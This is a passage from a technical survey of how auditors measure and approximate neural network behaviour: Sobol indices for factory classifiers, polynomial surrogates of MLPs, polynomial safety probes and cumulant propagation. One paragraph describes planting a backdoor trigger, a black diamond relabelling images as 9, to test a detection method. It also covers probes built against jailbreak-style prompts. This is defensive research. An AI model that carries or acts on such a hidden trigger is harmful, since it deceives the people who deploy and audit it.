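Active testing failed in one case, when the 70-billion-parameter model was the surrogate for a version of itself on a set of film reviews. Of the 136 reviews on which the audited model had the highest losses, 67% were mislabelled in the dataset, and the method worked again after Berrada and colleagues removed all 136. It probably failed because the surrogate was confident about these reviews and so gave them a low chance of selection. When one did enter the sample, it had both a high loss and a large weight, which distorted the estimate. A real failure on inputs about which the surrogate is confident would have the same effect.

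An auditor normally runs active testing only once, so Berrada and colleagues also used the bootstrap to estimate its error from a single run. Their nominal 95% intervals for this error contained the true value 88% of the time overall, and about 94% of the time in most settings with at least 100 labels. But the bootstrap only reuses losses already in the sample. If the sample contains no failures, every resample contains none, and the estimated error is too small.

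## Two factory image classifiers under changes of light and angle

Manufacturers use image classifiers to inspect parts on the production line, where the pictures vary with lighting and camera position. Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos*, measured how strongly such changes affect two classifiers. One recognises defects in weld seams, and the other checks the brand emblem on cars in BMW's factories.

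The method needs few runs because Bahr and colleagues take one image and use two or three settings, such as brightness and rotation, as the random inputs instead of the pixels. A degree-4 expansion in brightness, rotation and tilt has 35 terms, while a degree-2 expansion in the 50,176 pixels of a weld picture would have more than a billion. The network still receives a full picture on every run, but the surrogate only has to describe how the output depends on three settings. The auditor learns nothing, however, about changes that were not included, such as a scratched lens or a shadow across half the seam.

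### From a photograph to a polynomial

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose an image, a few changes to it, and a probability distribution for the size of each change.
2. Draw random settings and apply them to the image.
3. Run the network on each altered image and record the probability p that it gives to a class.
4. Convert each probability to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)).
5. Fit a polynomial chaos expansion to the logits.
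6. Compute the Sobol indices from the squared coefficients.

Bahr and colleagues use the logit because a probability lies between 0 and 1, while a polynomial can take any value. The logit runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, and it is 0 when p is one half. It also undoes much of the softmax step, which, as Hoyt and Owen found, adds interactions to a network's output. If the network computes a score z for each class, the logit for class k is

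zₖ − ln(sum of exp(zⱼ) over all other classes j).

With two classes, this is the difference between the two scores, and with more classes it is close to the score of class k minus the highest score among the other classes.

The random settings follow Beta distributions, which lie between two fixed limits and can be flat, peaked in the middle or peaked at the ends. The matching polynomials are the Jacobi polynomials, which reduce to the Legendre polynomials when the distribution is flat. Bahr and colleagues report the limits of each distribution but not its shape, although the Sobol indices depend on both.

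### The weld classifier

The weld classifier is a ResNet18, a standard image network, with 11.7 million parameters. Bahr and colleagues fine-tuned it on 26,666 pictures of aluminium welds, each showing either a good weld or one of five defects, such as burn-through or contamination. They did not rotate, tilt or brighten any of the training pictures.

They then altered one picture in 1,000 ways, chosen by Latin hypercube sampling, and fitted an expansion of total degree 4 by least squares. The table gives the resulting indices. The total indices are not in the paper but can be calculated from its figures.

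| Change | Range | Index on its own | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 to 2 times the original | 0.171 | 0.424 |
| Rotation | −30° to 30° | 0.110 | 0.297 |
| Tilt | −20° to 20° | 0.370 | 0.689 |

The interactions account for the remaining 35% of the variance: 0.162 for brightness and tilt, 0.096 for rotation and tilt, 0.030 for brightness and rotation, and 0.061 for all three together. The total index of tilt is therefore 0.370 + 0.162 + 0.096 + 0.061 = 0.689, so tilt is involved in more than two thirds of the variance. The total index of brightness is 0.424, more than twice its first-order index of 0.171.

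In discussing these numbers, the paper mistakenly gives brightness and rotation the lowest influence, "each with a value of 0.03", but 0.03 is the index of their interaction. Their individual indices are 0.171 and 0.110. An engineer who relied on that sentence would conclude that lighting hardly affects the classifier. The paper also uses "total Sobol indices" for variances that have not yet been divided by the overall variance, which is not the usual meaning of the term.

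Any network would show some interaction between brightness and angle because the brightness range includes 0. At 0 the picture is completely black and looks the same at every angle, so the effects of rotation and tilt must shrink as the picture darkens.

### The emblem classifier

The emblem classifier sorts pictures into three types of emblem and a class for anything else. Bahr and colleagues had access only to its output probabilities. They built a test rig with a camera, an adjustable lamp, a light meter and an angle scale. With it they photographed an emblem under 100 combinations of light (0 to 7,000 lux) and angle (−180° to 180°), rather than altering a picture on a computer.

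They fitted an expansion with powers up to 6 in one input and 5 in the other. Brightness alone had an index of 0.229, rotation alone 0.368, and their interaction 0.403. The total indices are 0.632 for brightness and 0.771 for rotation. An inspector who varied one input at a time would miss the 40% of the variance that comes from their interaction. As with the welds, some interaction is unavoidable, because the emblem can't be seen at any angle in a photograph taken in the dark.

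Ordinary polynomials are poorly suited to this rotation. Turning an emblem by −180° or by 180° puts it in the same position, so the output should be the same at both ends of the range. Sines and cosines of the angle always meet this condition, but a polynomial must use some of its terms just to approximate it. Bahr and colleagues tried only Jacobi polynomials and list other families as a subject for later research.

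### How well the expansions fit

Bahr and colleagues report a "relative error" of 0.057 for the welds and 0.23 for the emblems but do not define the term. They cite pygpc, a software package that two of them helped write, and its code offers several error measures. One is a root-mean-square error on separate test runs. Another leaves out up to 25 runs, one at a time, divides each prediction error by the size of the true output, and averages the results. This average cannot be converted to R², and it becomes very large if any run's logit is near 0, where the network is undecided. The next table shows what R² would be under three other common definitions.

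| Meaning of "relative error" | R² for welds | R² for emblems |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance missed | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Root-mean-square error ÷ standard deviation of the output | 0.997 | 0.95 |
| Root-mean-square error ÷ range of the output, if outputs are evenly spread | 0.96 | 0.37 |

The main result for the welds holds under all three. If the coefficients are accurate, no index can be wrong by more than 1 − R², and the index for tilt exceeds the one for brightness by far more than that. The fit could probably be improved without any new runs. Bahr and colleagues used 1,000 runs to fit 35 terms, or about 29 runs per term, while two or three are often enough. The same runs could support an expansion of degree 10, which has 286 terms. Comparing its indices with the published ones would show whether capping the degree at 4 distorted them.

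The paper's main finding for the emblem, that the interaction has the highest influence, is less secure because the interaction's index exceeds that of rotation by only 0.035. Even under the most favourable definition in the table, the expansion misses about 5% of the variance, enough to reverse the order. The coefficients are also less certain because they come from only 100 photographs, and small differences in the rig's setup would add noise.

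The pygpc tutorial *Validation of gPC approximation* compares a surrogate with the original model on 100,000 fresh samples. A proper check like this would be easy for the weld network, because a ResNet18 can classify that many pictures quickly. It would be harder for the emblems, because every test run would need another photograph.

### One image and one set of ranges

Both sets of indices describe one object, and Bahr and colleagues leave open whether they hold for the rest of the data. The indices may not, because the effect of light depends on what a picture shows. *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026) applies the same brightness shift to a whole set of pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothing. Brightening them helped the network recognise trousers, perhaps because of the gap between the legs.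 An auditor of the weld network could repeat the analysis for 100 pictures with 100,000 runs and report how much the indices vary.

Another option is to make the picture itself a random input. Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, did this for three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They varied the class of the photograph, twelve changes in groups of five and seven, and the order in which they applied the changes. They computed Sobol indices for units throughout each network, including its final outputs.

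Single changes had much smaller indices in this setting. Among the final outputs of a ResNet18, the one for jigsaw puzzles responded most to contrast, but contrast alone had an index of only 0.05. When the photographs differ, much of the variance comes from their content and from interactions, so these figures are not comparable with the 0.37 for tilt in the weld study. The order of the changes mattered mainly in combination with other inputs. Bahr and colleagues do not vary the order in which they rotate, tilt and brighten the weld picture.

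The ranges matter just as much. Suppose the weld network's logit responded linearly to tilt, and the auditor halved the range to between −10° and 10°. Every variance term involving tilt would fall to a quarter of its previous value. Tilt's own index would drop from 0.37 to about 0.19, while brightness would rise to 0.35 and rotation to 0.23. Tilt would go from the most influential of the three changes to the least, with no change to the network. An audit should therefore use ranges measured in the factory. A rig that turns an emblem through a full circle gives rotation a large share of the variance even if workers never mount an emblem more than a few degrees off.

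### Variance is not an error rate

A Sobol index measures how much the logit varies, not whether it crosses the point where the predicted class changes. It therefore cannot show that the changes harm the classifiers' accuracy, as Bahr and colleagues conclude. If the logit of the correct class varies between 5 and 9, its probability stays above 99%, and the network never makes a mistake. The indices would still add up to 1, and one change would still rank as the most influential.

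The logit also gives a lot of weight to differences that have no practical effect. It rises by 4.6 when the probability goes from 0.5 to 0.99, and by the same amount when it goes from 0.99 to 0.9999, although only the first change matters to the factory.

An auditor can use the same data to estimate the network's failure probability for that picture and those ranges. The estimate is the share of the 1,000 altered weld pictures that the network misclassified, and its standard error is at most about 1.6 percentage points. Bahr and colleagues do not report this share.

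Kharyuk and colleagues did measure accuracy, applying one change at a time to ImageNet's validation photographs. The table shows some of their results for ResNet18.

| Change | Correct first guesses |
|---|---|
| None | 69.7% |
| Mirror image | 69.6% |
| Brightness, 0.1 to 2.5 times the original | 64.0% |
| Rotation by up to 10° | 62.6% |
| Contrast, 0.01 to 3.5 times the original | 61.6% |
| Shift of all hues | 55.3% |

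Mirroring a photograph hardly affected accuracy but produced clear patterns of sensitivity inside the network. Ranking changes by their share of variance could therefore give quite a different order from ranking them by the errors they cause.

### Sobol indices without a surrogate

When a network takes little compute to run, an auditor can estimate Sobol indices directly, without fitting a polynomial. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (Miao and Matveev, 2025) does this for a small network that predicts diabetes from eight medical measurements. Using samples of up to 65,536 points, it finds that glucose, body mass index and age matter most. To test the ranking, Miao and Matveev retrained the network on only the four most influential measurements, and its accuracy was about 80%, close to the original 82.5%. When they retrained it on the other four,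 its accuracy was about 69%.

Miao and Matveev judged the method practically impossible to apply to image networks, since even the tiny pictures in CIFAR-10 have 3,072 pixel values each. They instead changed one pixel at a time, which cannot detect interactions between pixels.

Dividing the picture into regions is a compromise between single pixels and named changes. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) laid a grid of 11 by 11 squares over a picture and faded each square towards black by a random amount. They estimated the total index of each of the 121 squares by direct sampling. With 32 repetitions, this took 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 runs per picture. A degree-2 expansion in 121 inputs has 7,503 terms, so an ordinary least-squares fit would have needed several times as many runs.

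The result is a map of the parts of the picture that matter to the network. Comparing a square's total index with the index for that square alone also shows whether it interacts with other squares. In a picture of a lynx, for example, the tips of the ears mattered only in combination with an eye. To test the maps, Fel and colleagues checked how often the highest-scoring point lay inside a box drawn by people around the object. For a ResNet50 on one standard set of photographs, it did 89.6% of the time, compared with 86.4% for RISE, an earlier method that also hides random parts of the picture. Their method took 6.4 seconds per picture, compared with 13.2 for RISE.

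The same study shows how much the input distribution matters. Fel and colleagues first applied the method to film reviews using random masks that removed about half the words at a time, and the simpler technique of deleting one word at a time identified the important words better. With masks that removed far fewer words, the two methods performed about equally well.

Fel and colleagues' maps show which parts of a picture the network's output depends on. Bahr and colleagues' indices show which working conditions change that output, and a factory can act on these results more easily, for instance by fixing the lamp or the camera mount.

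The weld study had so few inputs that it hardly needed a surrogate. Direct sampling has no fitting error, and a ResNet18 can process many thousands of altered pictures with little computation. A surrogate was more useful in the emblem study, because each run required setting the lamp and the angle and taking a photograph. The estimator that Fel and colleagues used takes four runs per repetition when there are two inputs, so 100 photographs would allow only 25 repetitions. A variance estimated from 25 values is typically off by more than a quarter, whereas a polynomial fit uses all 100 photographs to estimate every coefficient.

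## Polynomials computed from the weights of a small network

The surrogates for the weld and emblem classifiers were built by running each network many times. An auditor with access to the weights can sometimes calculate a surrogate's coefficients directly from them instead. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) shows how to do this for a network with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs. Coefficients calculated this way have no sampling error.

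Such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs for each hidden unit i, yᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ. It applies a fixed nonlinear function φ to each sum and adds up the results with output weights vᵢ:

f(x) = v₁φ(y₁) + v₂φ(y₂) + … + constant.

The function φ is often ReLU or GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU.

### Why the best polynomial is a Hermite expansion

Suppose the inputs are independent and Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The Hermite polynomials ψₖ are then orthonormal, and every polynomial of total degree p or less is a weighted sum of those up to degree p. If the weights are aₖ and cₖ = E[f·ψₖ], the mean squared error of the sum is

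E[f²] − Σcₖ² + Σ(aₖ − cₖ)².

Only the last part depends on the weights, and it is zero when each aₖ equals cₖ. The least-squares polynomial of degree p is therefore the network's Hermite expansion cut off after degree p, which is a polynomial chaos expansion. The same is true for correlated Gaussian inputs, because a linear change of variables makes them independent without changing any polynomial's degree.

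### The linear terms

The coefficient of input xⱼ is E[f·xⱼ], an average over all the inputs at once. Stein's lemma reduces it to averages over one variable. The density p(z) of a standard normal variable z has the slope p′(z) = −z·p(z), so integration by parts gives

E[g(z)·z] = −∫g(z)p′(z)dz = ∫g′(z)p(z)dz = E[g′(z)].

Each yᵢ is a sum of Gaussian variables and so is Gaussian itself. We can split xⱼ into a multiple of yᵢ − E[yᵢ] and a remainder that is independent of yᵢ. The remainder averages out, which leaves

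E[φ(yᵢ)·xⱼ] = Cov(yᵢ, xⱼ)·E[φ′(yᵢ)].

With independent standard inputs, the covariance is just the weight wᵢⱼ. Adding up the hidden units gives the coefficient of xⱼ:

Σ vᵢ·wᵢⱼ·E[φ′(yᵢ)], summed over i.

The slope of a ReLU is 1 when its input is positive and 0 otherwise, so E[φ′(yᵢ)] is the probability that unit i is active. Apart from a constant, the best linear surrogate is the same network with each ReLU replaced by multiplication by that probability. Correlated inputs change the probabilities but not the formula.

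### The quadratic terms

The quadratic terms require averages such as E[φ(y)·xⱼxₖ], where y is the weighted sum for one hidden unit. Belrose and Rigg write each input as a linear function of y plus a remainder independent of y, xⱼ = rⱼ + sⱼy + εⱼ. Multiplying out gives

E[φ(y)xⱼxₖ] = sⱼsₖE[φ(y)y²] + (rⱼsₖ + rₖsⱼ)E[φ(y)y] + (rⱼrₖ + Cov(εⱼ, εₖ))E[φ(y)].

Every average of φ on the right involves only y. These averages have exact formulas for ReLU and GELU, and other functions need only one-dimensional numerical integration. Higher degrees work the same way, with higher powers of y.

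For ReLU units and independent standard inputs, the coefficient of the product xⱼxₖ simplifies to

Σ vᵢ·wᵢⱼ·wᵢₖ·qᵢ, summed over i,

where qᵢ is the probability density of yᵢ at zero. A hidden unit therefore contributes to the interaction between two inputs if it gives weight to both and its sum is often near the kink.

### One ReLU unit

A single unit f = ReLU(z) with a standard normal input z has mean 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. Since f² equals z² when z is positive and 0 otherwise, its mean is half that of z², or 1/2. The variance of f is therefore 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341.

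| Degree | Coefficient | Coefficient squared | Share of variance | R² up to this degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.250 | 73.3% | 0.733 |
| 2 | 1/(2√π) ≈ 0.282 | 0.080 | 23.3% | 0.967 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.967 |
| 4 | −0.081 | 0.007 | 1.9% | 0.986 |

The quadratic surrogate is 0.199 + 0.5z + 0.199z². It is accurate where most inputs lie but not far outside that range. At z = −5, the unit returns 0 but the surrogate returns 2.69.

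*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) also includes the squared coefficients, as the coefficients of the first terms in the series 1/(2π) + ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + …, which gives the average product of two ReLU units whose standard normal inputs have correlation ρ. For a network without offsets, an auditor can use the full formula to calculate the variance of the whole network's output, and therefore the surrogate's R², without running the network.

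Two units are enough to produce an interaction. For f = ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a − b), the formulas above give the surrogate b + 0.564ab. The linear effect of b accounts for 73% of the variance, the interaction for 23%, and higher-degree terms for the remaining 3%.

The fit is much worse for units that are rarely active. For example, ReLU(z − 2) is active for only 2.3% of inputs. The linear term explains 9% of its variance, and the linear and quadratic terms together explain only 35%. A network that uses such a unit to detect a rare condition would be hard to audit with a low-degree polynomial, even one with exact coefficients.

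### Handwritten digits

Belrose and Rigg tested the method on a ReLU network with one hidden layer. They trained it on MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and saved copies of the network throughout training. They computed linear and quadratic surrogates for each copy, modelling the images as a mixture of ten Gaussian distributions, one per digit, with the same means and covariances as the real images.

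During the first few hundred training steps, both surrogates fitted the network increasingly well. The linear surrogate's fit began to get much worse between steps 500 and 1,000 and kept declining until about step 4,000, while the quadratic surrogate's fit hardly changed. Belrose and Rigg conclude that the network first learned mostly linear features and then mostly quadratic ones. The early improvement is less certain, because it disappeared when they compared the predicted class probabilities instead of the variance.

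At the end of training, the quadratic surrogate still explained over 95% of the variance. This is consistent with Hoyt and Owen's finding that the scores of a different digit network had a mean dimension below 2. However, the 95% applies to samples from the Gaussian mixture, not to real digits. People find it hard to tell such samples from real MNIST digits, but this would not be true of most photographs.

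A second experiment tested the surrogate on real images. The linear surrogate has 784 coefficients for each of the ten digits. A singular value decomposition of these coefficients gives ten directions in pixel space, ordered by how strongly they affect the surrogate's output. Belrose and Rigg removed the leading directions from the test images and ran the original network on the result. With four directions removed, the network's accuracy was below 50%. With all ten removed, it did little better than guessing, though people could still read the digits. The surrogates' accuracy fell at almost the same rate as the network's.

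This is better evidence than a high R² alone, because the surrogate correctly predicted how the network would respond to altered images. The evidence would be stronger if the experiment had also removed, for comparison, the four directions along which the images vary most. The experiment tested only the largest linear effects, so it does not show whether the quadratic coefficients are equally reliable.

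### Limits of the calculation

The derivation requires a Gaussian input to the hidden layer. In a deeper network, the second hidden layer receives the outputs of the first, which are no longer Gaussian, so it needs the approximations described in the next section.

The number of terms is a problem even with one hidden layer. For each output, a quadratic in 784 pixels has 307,720 quadratic terms, and a cubic has about 81 million cubic terms. Finding the quadratic coefficients for the Gaussian mixture would require solving a linear system whose matrix has 9.47 × 10¹⁰ entries, too many to fit in the memory of a single large graphics processor.

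For independent standard normal inputs, different products of inputs are uncorrelated, so this matrix is diagonal and the problem disappears. Belrose and Rigg therefore computed the coefficients for that distribution first, then adjusted them by gradient descent on samples from the mixture. This means the quadratic surrogate in the digit experiment involved sampling, but the test with removed directions only needed the linear surrogate to be good.

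### Polynomials inside language models

Language models contain many networks of this size. Each layer of a transformer, the standard architecture, has a feed-forward block, usually with one hidden layer. The block transforms the internal vector for each token (a word or part of a word). Belrose and Rigg also derive formulas for the gated blocks in many recent models, which multiply two weighted sums after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. Deriving these formulas does not show whether low-degree polynomials fit the blocks.

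Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, measured how well linear and quadratic fits approximate feed-forward blocks on recorded text instead of Gaussian inputs. Across all 36 blocks of three small models (GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m), the best linear fit explained from 22% to more than 99% of a block's output variance, and neighbouring blocks often differed greatly. Adding a quadratic term usually raised R² by less than 0.01, and by at most 0.13. In two blocks of the larger TinyLlama-1.1B, the linear fit explained only 4% to 7% of the variance.

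These results are much worse than those for MNIST, but the quadratic term was restricted to 16 combinations of the 768 inputs. A full quadratic has 295,296 products of two inputs and might do better, though it would need far more data than the 15,000 tokens per block in the main survey.

Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, tried higher-degree polynomials on GPT-2. Balogh subtracted the best linear fit from each block's output and fitted polynomials of degree 2 to 7 to the remainder, for the tokens where the remainder was largest. On new tokens, these polynomials explained at most 6% of the variance in layer 9 and 26% in layer 11. Balogh argues that the blocks act like switches, with some units turning on only for exceptional tokens. This is consistent with the calculation for ReLU(z − 2), where a quadratic approximated a rarely active unit poorly.

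The results for high degrees are less informative, because a shortage of data could explain part of the failure. The study reduced the inputs to 50 variables, and a full cubic in 50 variables has 23,426 terms. It took the top tenth of 100,000 tokens and set aside 30% of that tenth for testing, which left about 7,000 tokens for fitting.

A high R² does not guarantee that a surrogate can replace the block. When Whipp replaced the first block of llama-160m with a linear fit that had an R² of 0.96, the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose from 41 to 117. In the third block of GPT-2, R² was 0.996, but one direction of the output accounted for nearly all the variance. For the median output value, R² was only 0.16.

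*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) replaced single blocks with linear fits in six models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. In GPT-2 Large, no replacement raised perplexity by more than 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, the increases ranged from 1.9% to 513%. A small increase does not necessarily mean that the block is nearly linear. Each block's output is added to a vector that bypasses the block, so replacing a block that contributes little has little effect on perplexity, even if the fit is poor.

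### Building layers that are already polynomials

Another approach is to design the network so that no approximation is needed. A bilinear layer computes two weighted sums of its inputs for each hidden unit and multiplies them, with no other nonlinear function. Without offsets, each of its outputs is exactly a quadratic, xᵀQx, where an auditor can calculate the matrix Q from the weights. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, rewrote this as

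λ₁(u₁·x)² + λ₂(u₂·x)² + …,

where the uᵢ are the eigenvectors of Q and the λᵢ its eigenvalues. In small image classifiers, a handful of eigenvectors per class preserved nearly all the accuracy. Many of them looked like pen strokes or edges of clothing when displayed as images.

Pearce and colleagues also examined a language model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple stories. They found an interaction between negations such as "not" and features that make negative words more likely. Together they made positive words more likely, but neither alone had much effect on this output. Some of the adaptive expansions described earlier would miss such an interaction. The researchers say they hand-picked this example, and they needed a separate method trained on text to identify the features.

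Bilinear layers perform almost as well as standard ones. In tests with models of about 30 million parameters, SwiGLU, a common gated layer, needed 6% less training data to reach the same loss, but had almost no advantage for equal training time. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* describes models with 500 million parameters in which the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, is also polynomial. These models needed about 4% more data than standard ones. Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama-1.1B to bilinear layers by training it on another 400 million tokens. Its loss was then about 0.05 higher than that of an unconverted copy with the same extra training.

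If every part of a network is polynomial, the depth of the network is less of an obstacle. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, calculate how similar two such networks A and B are from their weights:

similarity = E[A(x)·B(x)] / √(E[|A(x)|²]·E[|B(x)|²]),

where the averages are over independent standard normal inputs. The result is 1 only if the two networks are the same function up to a positive factor. The calculation works through the layers one at a time, so it never has to write out the full polynomial.

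To test the measure, the researchers planted a backdoor in a network that reads house numbers. They stamped a small black diamond on 10% of the training images and labelled those images as 9. Comparing outputs on clean images did not reveal the change, but the new measure detected it and traced it to the output for 9. An auditor could use this to check whether further training has altered a network in unexpected ways, but would need the earlier version. The method also requires a polynomial architecture, so it does not apply to the standard language models that companies deploy.

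### Polynomial classifiers on activations

Polynomials can also be useful in a standard language model without approximating any part of it. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, to predict something about the text, such as whether a prompt is harmful. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) add higher-degree terms to such a probe and call the result a truncated polynomial classifier.

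A full quadratic is again too large. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that full quadratic probes were too expensive to train on models with 768 or more activations per layer. They would also have brought no benefit in that study, which predicted whether a noun was singular or plural, because linear probes did at least as well. Oldfield and colleagues avoid the problem with a low-rank form. For an activation vector z, the part of degree k is

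λ₁(u₁·z)ᵏ + λ₂(u₂·z)ᵏ + … + λ₆₄(u₆₄·z)ᵏ,

with separate numbers λ and vectors u for each degree. For a model with 5,376 activations, a classifier of degree 5 has about 1.4 million parameters, while a full quadratic alone would have 14 million.

Training starts with an ordinary linear probe, then adds one degree at a time up to degree 5, freezing the terms already fitted. A user can therefore stop at any degree and still have a working classifier. The user can also evaluate higher degrees only for prompts where the lower degrees give an uncertain classification. This gave nearly the same accuracy as the full polynomial for only slightly more computation than the linear probe.

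The main tests used WildGuardMix, a dataset of prompts labelled harmful or harmless, many of them written to evade detection. It has 86,800 examples for training and 1,700 for testing. The table shows test-set F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of warnings that were correct. The quadratic probe is a separate low-rank classifier, and the small neural network has about as many parameters as the polynomial.

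| Language model | Linear probe | Quadratic probe | Small neural network | Polynomial of degree 5 | Gain over linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 | 1.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 | 1.24 |

The gains over linear probes are small. Oldfield and colleagues averaged over five training runs, but an accuracy near 88% on 1,700 test prompts still has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points from the sampling of prompts alone. The comparison between classifiers is somewhat more precise than that because they were all tested on the same prompts. But for some kinds of harm, such as requests for private information about individuals, the polynomial was almost 10 points more accurate than the linear probe on Gemma.

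The input distribution affected the scores more than the polynomial's degree did. On held-out prompts from the training set, the linear probe for Gemma scored 97.83, almost 10 points more than on the test set. The polynomial's advantage was also larger on one unfamiliar dataset, ToxicChat, where it scored 57.66 and the linear probe scored 46.27. Both scores were so low partly because fewer prompts are labeled harmful in ToxicChat.

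An auditor can calculate exactly how much each pair of activations contributed to a decision, which is not possible with an ordinary neural network. In practice, the list of pairs is hard to use. The quadratic version scored a request for instructions to build a nuclear bomb at 18.11, and the pairs with the largest contributions added only 0.005 each. The coefficients also do not give Sobol indices, because the terms are not orthonormal under the distribution of the activations.

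## Estimating the average output of deep random networks from their weights

Belrose and Rigg's formulas cover only one hidden layer, because the values that reach the next layer are no longer Gaussian. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, handle further layers by tracking how far the values in each one depart from Gaussian. Their method estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain stack of fully connected layers, from its weights, without running it on any inputs.

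Wu and colleagues approximate the probability distribution of the values in each layer. Their method therefore gives only averages, not the predictions for individual inputs that a fitted surrogate gives.

Each network in the study has L hidden layers of n units, independent standard normal inputs and no offsets. The weights are untrained and drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The method estimates the output of one particular network, whereas much of the theory of random networks describes the average over all possible weights.

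### Cumulants

Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first cumulant of a variable is its mean, and the second cumulant of two variables is their covariance. The third cumulant of X, Y and Z is the average product of their deviations from their means,

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[(X − E[X])(Y − E[Y])(Z − E[Z])].

From the fourth order on, the definition also subtracts whatever the lower orders already explain. For four variables with mean 0,

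κ(W, X, Y, Z) = E[WXYZ] − E[WX]E[YZ] − E[WY]E[XZ] − E[WZ]E[XY].

Cumulants of order three and above are zero for Gaussian variables, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. If we add m similar independent variables and scale the sum to keep its variance fixed, its third cumulant falls as 1/√m and its fourth as 1/m. Wide layers are easier to handle because each unit's input is a sum of many terms and is therefore nearly Gaussian.

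### One layer at a time

The method, called cumulant propagation, keeps all cumulants up to some order K. With K = 2, it works as follows:

1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no covariance.
2. Multiply by the weight matrix W. The vector of means μ becomes Wμ, and the covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ.
3. Treat each unit's weighted sum as Gaussian, and calculate the mean and variance of its ReLU from one-dimensional integrals.
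4. For each pair of units, multiply the covariance of their weighted sums by the probability that the first is active and the probability that the second is active.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every hidden layer, apply the last weight matrix, and return the means.

Step 4 keeps only the first term of a Hermite expansion, which is the ρ/4 in the earlier series for two ReLU units with correlation ρ. In a layer of 256 units, a typical correlation is about 1/16, which makes the next term only 2% as large. But for a unit paired with itself, ρ is 1 and the first term alone would miss 27% of the variance, so step 3 calculates variances separately. Wu and colleagues treat repeated units similarly at higher orders, and for odd K they also track one summary number from the next order up. When they removed both refinements, the error stopped shrinking as the networks became wider.

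With a larger K, the method also corrects for the sums not being exactly Gaussian. If Z is a unit's weighted sum and Y is a Gaussian variable with the same mean and variance, the leading corrections to the mean are

E[φ(Z)] ≈ E[φ(Y)] + κ₃·E[φ‴(Y)]/6 + κ₄·E[φ⁗(Y)]/24,

where φ is the nonlinear function and κ₃ and κ₄ are the third and fourth cumulants of Z. The averages of the derivatives are the Hermite coefficients of φ. Integration by parts makes them well defined even for ReLU, which has a kink.

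For example, suppose a unit in the second hidden layer applies ReLU to y = ReLU(a) − ReLU(b), where a and b are independent standard normal inputs. The mean of y is 0 and its variance is 0.682. Treating y as Gaussian gives an average output of √(0.682/(2π)) ≈ 0.329, which is 17% higher than the true average of 1/(2√π) ≈ 0.282. Correcting for the fourth cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.313, while the third cumulant has no effect because y is symmetric. If y instead combines 256 independent ReLU terms, half added and half subtracted, and is scaled to the same variance, the Gaussian estimate is only about 0.04% too high.

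### Accuracy and cost

For a fixed number of layers, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ. The K-th cumulants form a table of nᴷ numbers, and passing it through a weight matrix takes about nᴷ⁺¹ operations. To reach a mean squared error of ε², Wu and colleagues choose the smallest K for which 1/nᴷ is at most ε². Their method then takes at most about n²/ε² operations. Sampling also takes about n²/ε² operations, because it needs about 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each.

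To do better than sampling, they store the largest table as products of smaller ones when K is 3 or more. This reduces the computation by a factor of about n, to about n/ε², without changing the answer. Their proof covers polynomial nonlinearities, a fixed number of layers, and errors ε² no larger than about 1/n². At width 256, sampling needs about 65,536 runs to reach an error of 1/n².

The theorem gives no minimum width for the advantage to appear, so Wu and colleagues also tested ReLU networks of width 256. They used about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. On networks with two hidden layers, the best versions of their method had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling did for the same number of operations. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times lower, and in some cases the method needed less than a hundredth of the operations to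 reach the same error as sampling. Spreading the samples more evenly improved on plain sampling by at most a factor of about ten. Results for GELU and tanh networks were similar to those for ReLU.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. For networks with two hidden layers, the method still beat sampling on running time, but it generally did much worse than the operation counts suggest. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that the method is often slower than sampling and that nobody has seriously optimised the code. The operation counts also leave out redundant work that the current code does on symmetric tables.

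### Deeper networks

Unlike sampling, cumulant propagation becomes less accurate as layers are added, because each layer introduces a small error that carries into later layers. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its mean squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, which roughly matches their tests. With eight hidden layers of width 256, their method began to perform worse than sampling when K reached 4.

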